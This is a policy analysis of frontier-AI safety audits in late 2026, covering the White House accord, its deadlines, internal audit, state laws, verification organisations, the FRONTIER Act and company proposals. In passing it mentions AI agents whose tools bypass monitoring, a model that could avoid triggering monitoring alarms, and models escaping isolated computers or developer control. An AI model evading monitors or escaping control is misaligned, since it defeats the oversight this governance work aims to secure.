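Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page accord of 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not. Although "super intelligence" is in its name, the accord is about today's AI, because that is Trump's preferred term for the technology, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies should have if they train and deploy frontier models:

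1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
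4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Suppose a company wants to keep a model in training off the internet. In the first layer, engineers block outside connections and set an alarm. The internal team then tries to connect from several training machines. The outside auditor repeats some of these attempts and looks for machines the team forgot. If one is connected, the board committee asks who is responsible and when they will fix it.

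The accord is broader than the government's testing scheme because it covers training as well as release. It would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the accord creates no legal duties, and it leaves open whether governments should later turn its measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

### How internal audit would work

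The second layer resembles internal audit, which banks and large listed companies have long had. Internal auditors are employees or contractors of the company, so under the international definitions their work is a first-party check. They can still be useful if they don't report to the managers whose work they examine. Usually the head of internal audit reports to a committee of the board, which approves the yearly audit plan and can object if managers try to cut the budget.

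Suppose a company requires monitoring software to watch every AI agent that can change the company's code. The internal auditor uses computing records to list the 4,000 agents that ran last month, picks 100 at random, and finds no monitoring logs for six of them. That suggests about 240 agents were unmonitored. All six came from one research team whose tools bypass the monitor. The auditor reports this to the committee, gets a named manager to agree to a date for the repair, and later draws a new sample. Even if all 100 agents had logs, up to about 120 of the 4,000 could still be unmonitored by the rule of three, so the auditor might want a larger sample.

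*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines what internal audits should cover and who should carry them out. Audits of individual models give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but audits of whole systems and company governance cover more and stay useful for longer, because safety increasingly depends on how a company controls its models. The paper favours a mixed team under an internal Chief Audit Executive. Such a team can bring in outside specialists for particular jobs while giving fewer people access to the most sensitive information.

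A company could also outsource the whole function, but it should not hire its external auditor to do it. If it did, one firm would handle both the second and third layers and would be checking its own work. The accord has no conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

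| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

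The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one in December and receive the first report years later without missing any of these dates. The commitment on board meetings is also weak, because the companies only "aim" to hold them.

An auditor normally needs a standard before starting, but these auditors will arrive a month before the standards are due. The companies could use that month to get the auditors' advice, but that would create the same conflict of interest as the 2023 letter's plan, which let experts audit protocols they had helped to write.

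The White House's wording could cause another problem. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety", but under the accord they are supposed to check whether the company's controls work. If the internal team runs the monitoring, somebody else will have to check it.

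By early December none of the six companies appears to have named an auditor for the accord. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI could cite the evaluators they had already announced, including METR, but it is unclear whether the White House would count those arrangements. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would have less than a month to find someone qualified in a field of a few hundred specialists.

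### What the accord leaves undefined

Desai, whose firm Schellman sells such assessments, has made the most detailed criticism of the third layer. Schellman could gain from strict rules that favour accredited firms, but Desai's main complaint holds regardless of that interest. The accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

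Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from audit firms, which know how to check a company's records and controls. An audit firm might confirm that staff answered every alarm from a monitoring system without noticing that a model could avoid setting it off. A technical evaluator might find that flaw but miss that staff had stopped answering the alarms. A competent audit would need both kinds of expertise, but a company that hired either one could say it had kept its promise.

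Independence is equally open to interpretation. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it later assesses. An assessor could also be a consulting firm that sells the developer's models to its own clients. Desai wants assessors to disclose such relationships before they start and to have someone else review their work.

The accord's biggest gap is that each company may write its own standard, as the commitment to have "minimum internal standards" by the end of January suggests. One company might require monitoring of every AI agent and another might require monitoring of only one in 100, and an auditor could truthfully report that both met their standards. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection would be weaker if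 the companies agreed on shared minimum standards at their regular meetings, though they would still be writing their own rules.

The auditors' reports go to the board committee, with no requirement to publish even a summary. Customers may therefore hear that an outside auditor has assessed a company without learning what the auditor looked at. Desai thinks a report should state its scope, limits and important findings clearly enough for customers and regulators to judge how much to rely on it.

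After a bad finding, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. There is no time limit, no duty to tell anyone outside the company, and no requirement to delay a release. Desai expects the process to be tested most seriously when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow an audit's scope. The committee may also struggle to overrule management. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him.

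An earlier episode at OpenAI suggests that finding a problem is often easier than getting someone to act on it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about the cybersecurity of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal audit team might have taken such a warning to the board, but somebody with authority would still have had to slow down the testing.

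### The case for a voluntary accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models, even though the accord is an agreement to hire external auditors. METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI shows that outsiders can learn a lot if they get access and enough time.

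The company leaders made a more modest case. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said the companies would do more. He also said they needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious, saying AI had "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion.

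The best argument for the accord is speed. Trump opposes new AI legislation and Congress has not agreed on any, so in the short run the alternative was probably no federal commitment to audits. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have auditors about three months after signing. Lawmakers could also learn from a voluntary trial which kinds of audit find real problems, but only if the companies publish enough of the results. Otherwise, companies could cite the existence of audits as a reason not to require better ones.

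Duball found no enforcement mechanism, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that broke its promise. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use AI for harm, but hiring a weak auditor is not a crime. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can in some cases punish companies for misleading the public about their practices. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

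The task force could add some pressure. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and also co-leads a working group on the accord. Its leaders warned companies in October that late reports of incidents and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", and one of them is building a system for companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

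At that meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Gold (2026) first reported the announcement in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force has 120 days from 15 October, so its work should end in mid-February 2027, soon after the last of the accord's deadlines.

### Which checks suit government and which suit hired auditors

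Stein and colleagues propose dividing audits between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would take part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need deep access to a model. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check companies' governance and security, as they already do in other industries, and run tests that need only ordinary access.

The two American schemes partly follow this division. Government staff test for dangerous cyber capabilities, where they can use classified knowledge and where leaked results could help attackers. Hired auditors check internal controls, which takes months of learning how a company works. Companies can also pay auditors more than the government pays its staff.

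But no government body approves the accord's auditors, inspects their work or can ban a bad one. The task force's working group could begin to fill this gap without new legislation by publishing minimum qualifications and asking the companies to follow them. If the companies agreed, CAISI could also repeat part of each audit, as the colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

Government testers also have conflicts of interest. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may both value and fear a model's hacking ability. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones may be reluctant to ask for a delay. Congress and the public could more easily check a civilian agency that published its procedures, although the agency would still need the NSA's help with classified threats.

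The two kinds of checker also need each other's findings. If the NSA discovers that a model can break out of a common type of isolated computer, the auditor assessing the company's isolation needs to know. If the auditor discovers that employees have been using the model for months without monitoring, a test of the launch version is only a partial check. As far as the public knows, neither scheme has a procedure for sharing such results. The government could give security clearances to a few auditors at each company, and the companies could agree to send serious audit findings to CAISI.

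The schemes compare as follows on the six questions, with internal audit included because the accord relies on it.

| Question | Government testing | External auditor under the accord | Internal audit team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The government, but the developer has to agree to the test | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The government | Not stated, but presumably the company | The company |
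| Against what standard? | Classified cyber benchmarks, with no published pass mark | Not defined, but possibly the company's own standards | The company's own controls |
| With what access? | The model, shortly before launch | Not stated | Whatever the company allows, which could be everything |
| Who sees the result? | Officials, who share it with the developer "as appropriate" | The board committee | The board committee |
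| Who can act on it? | The developer | The company and its board | The company and its board |

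## American bills for licensed independent verifiers

The White House accord lets each company decide who is qualified to audit it. Several proposals for federal law would have the government decide instead, mostly by licensing or registering private verifiers. Congress has passed none of them. The only American law that requires audits of frontier developers is an Illinois state law.

### Audit duties in the states

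In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check that they were complying with the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was to covering models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, not to audits in particular.

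A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A developer can comply by stating that no outsiders were involved, as it can under the Seoul commitments.

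New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Lobbying may not have been the only reason. The software industry had argued since 2024 that adequate standards for such audits did not exist, and supporters of auditing largely agreed.

Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier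 AI*, 2026).

The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a vague framework has little risk of failing the audit. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes xAI's framework under the California law as "barebones".

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, sees a second weakness in the Illinois law, which requires "demonstrated competence" of auditors but gives no state agency explicit power to define it. Because developers choose and pay the auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

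Two other states have taken up a different design, the independent verification organisation (IVO). Virginia ordered a formal study of IVOs in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, the design's main advocate.

### How an independent verification organisation works

The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting them. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* sets out a voluntary version. Applied to an invented chatbot for teenagers, it would work like this:

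1. **The state sets an outcome.** For example, chatbots must not encourage teenagers to harm themselves.
2. **The state licenses verifiers.** Each must have relevant experts and be independent of the AI industry.
3. **A verifier writes technical criteria.** It might allow at most one harmful reply in 1,000 conversations. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 3,000 clean test conversations to support that.
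4. **The company volunteers its chatbot,** and the verifier tests it.
5. **A chatbot that passes gets a seal of approval.** The state could add a legal benefit, such as some protection from lawsuits.
6. **The checks continue.** A chatbot that gets worse loses its seal, and a verifier that loses its independence loses its licence.

The division of labour lets verifiers replace an outdated test without waiting for legislators. But two verifiers may write different criteria for the same outcome, and a company can pick the easier set.

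The legal benefit in step 5 may make it harder for people harmed by a certified product to win compensation, such as the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot. The seal would have to be very reliable to justify that.

Fathom no longer thinks a voluntary scheme is enough for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. It wants verification to be compulsory for those risks, as it would be under the main bills in Congress.

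### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed IVOs, and large developers would have had to hire one. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, justifies using private bodies on the grounds that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

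Eight days later, with no such law in place, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was right, officials had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established way to contest it.

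On 23 July, the week the Hugging Face break-in became public, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's main safety provisions as a bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sorts them into three tiers.

| Tier | Size over the past three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
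| Frontier developer | Any | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly audit of whether it follows its safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

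The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute. The IVO judges whether these companies' safety frameworks are good enough, which the Illinois auditors do not do. The IVO's review also covers models that only employees use.

An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not ask the IVO to soften it first. The company would have 14 days to describe what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether its planned response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a redacted copy and send the government a summary with the IVO's opinion.

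### The standard the verifiers would apply

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO assesses whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

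This is a much weaker test than "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion. The test therefore allows more danger from more useful models.

It also requires IVOs to estimate benefits. Biosecurity and hacking experts have no special skill at that, and the developer, which has the best commercial data, has a strong incentive to be optimistic. Numerical risk limits like those discussed earlier would avoid this problem.

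### What happens after a bad report

Under the bill, a company can be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a reporting deadline or misrepresenting what it has done. The bill has no explicit fine for ignoring an IVO's recommendation, for example by changing nothing after the IVO reports that the company's monitoring of its AI agents is inadequate.

Bullock criticised the June draft for the same gap. The FRONTIER Act partly closes it by requiring the official in charge to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Publicity would also put pressure on the company. But a clear penalty in the law would be safer, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that interpret their powers broadly.

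An IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. Defying an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

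*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the Secretary does not have to act on a warning, and that the duty to send one covers only the top tier, although the emergency power covers every frontier developer. The bill also gives the new office in charge no money and no power to demand documents during an investigation. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

### Verifiers that compete by being lenient

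Developers would choose their own IVO and presumably pay it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their securities.

Supporters expect verifiers' reputations to help. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argues that no developer will want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but this preference rewards speed and good service more than rigour. A developer with something to hide would be happy with a fast, competent firm that asked few difficult questions.

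The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This is a clever rule because an IVO risks more by leaving a problem unreported than by angering its client. But it could also lead IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable flaw, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

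The threat works only if somebody discovers the bad assessments. The government could order a second assessment to check the first, as the colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Since the top tier has about five companies, the government could afford to do this often.

The bill also weakens IVOs' incentive to be careful by making them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. A careless IVO could lose its licence but would not have to compensate victims.

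Other proposals would change who picks and pays the verifier. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. This proposal comes closest to the reforms that worked in Gujarat.

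Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter separation between industry money and standards. Only funds from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Any company that contributed would also commit to providing access to its models for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw its funding or the access.

### The federal proposals compared

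OpenAI's own blueprint, published in June, would strengthen CAISI and have developers hire outside auditors. Fathom considers it the weakest of the three early proposals because developers would hire the auditors themselves and the government would only advise on releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint, argues that the obligations it lists form a sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI did not state.

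Two later proposals came from Anthropic. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the table, a dash means no information.

| Question | Great American AI Act draft | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's November outline |
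|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer, or the government by random assignment | Presumably the developer, from registered evaluators | — |
| Who pays? | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Possibly the government or a pooled fund | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result | — |
| Against what standard? | The developer's framework, and acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk | An audit method set by CAISI | The evaluator's own assessment of four kinds of risk | A list of catastrophic risks | Risk assessments required by law |
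| With what access? | "Sufficient" company materials | — | Unredacted reports, the best models and answers to questions | — | Evaluators inside the company |
| Who sees the result? | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask | Policymakers | The public, through the evaluator's published review | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours if a risk is imminent | — |
| Who can act on it? | Courts, at the request of attorneys general | The developer | A government agency, directly or through the courts | A court, at the government's request | The government, by blocking risky training |

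The FRONTIER Act keeps most of the provisions in the first column, but it gives independent verification organizations (IVOs) access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It also gives the public a redacted report and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

### How Anthropic's positions differ

An Anthropic spokesperson said the October draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft and the framework differ on both main questions about licensed verifiers.

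In June, Anthropic recommended "exploring a licensing system" for evaluators, alongside published standards, ratings and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. Under the October draft, evaluators would only register with the Commerce Department. Unlike licensing, registration doesn't require anyone to decide that they are competent.

The June framework and the October draft differ more over when the government could block a model. One of the options the framework offers lawmakers would let an agency stop a developer from releasing more models if the required evaluation was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. Under the October draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from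 a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and officials would also have to persuade a court.

Suppose a developer gives its evaluator three days with a new model, and the evaluator reports that this was too little time to reach a conclusion. Under the June option, the agency could hold back the developer's next release until someone did a proper evaluation. Under the October draft, the developer could go ahead, because nobody would have the evidence to show an imminent risk. The June option puts much of the burden on the developer, as the 2023 letter did, while the October draft puts it on the government.

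Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim is plausible because the government stopped Fable 5 without going to court first. The FRONTIER Act also limits federal officials, who can restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency orders. But it lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

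Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legal language for a few offices and did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. He added that some newer ideas were not ready for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and objects that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. The objection is fair because a lawmaker who wanted a stronger bill would then have to explain why even a company that presents itself as focused on safety had asked for less.

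Anthropic has promised some changes and conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In June, the company had opposed overriding any state law unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's framework.

Amodei's November outline would give the government more power than either earlier document. It would let the government block risky training as well as releases, put evaluators inside laboratories, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

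### The opponents' case and the replies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that leading companies will shape rules that only they can afford to follow.

The FRONTIER Act is fairly well protected against this, because its heaviest duties fall on the leading companies. Its sponsors stress in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that it leaves startups alone. The yearly audit applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. If each audit cost $1 million, three of them would add at most 0.3 per cent to that spending.

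King thinks the exemptions are too generous. A company with $10 billion in spending but no revenue would escape both the top and middle tiers. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing might no longer be covered by the law. King would let officials move the threshold in either direction and add a test based on capabilities.

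Capture could also happen through the verifiers. King hopes that engineers who used to work at major AI companies will set up IVOs. They would know where to look for problems, but they might also own shares in the companies they assess, have friends there or later take jobs there. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to officials and calls for Congress's audit office to report every year on whether IVOs are still independent.

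The hardest objection to answer is that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", as Nguyen and colleagues put it. Supporters reply that this is why the FRONTIER Act writes no particular tests into law, and that a verifier with obsolete methods would lose its licence.

That reply addresses outdated tests but not the lack of good ones. Before granting a licence, the government must find that every part of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. An honest official might conclude that nobody can promise this yet. Developers' duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the first suitable licence is granted, so if officials licensed nobody, it would never begin. If they licensed applicants anyway, the finding would overstate what verifiers can do.

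Nguyen and colleagues suggest a more honest approach, in which verifiers would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and would state that confidence in early results is only provisional. Congress could adopt this approach by changing the finding to require the best available methods and a public account of their limits.

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states opposed the June draft because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Bullock had called the draft harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws, but King quotes him calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

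The narrower version would still displace the Illinois audits. If Congress passed it in March 2027, large developers would have until March 2028 to arrange their first federal audit, about two months after the Illinois audits are due to begin. The IVO assessments would come later. Licensing rules would be due by the end of August 2027, and if the first licence followed six months later, the largest developers would have until early 2029 to hire an IVO.

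### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed the committee to take it up that month and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill does not appear to have reached a vote by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

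In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, have been preparing a separate bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said this bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic's framework and Amodei's outline are policy proposals, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft bill.
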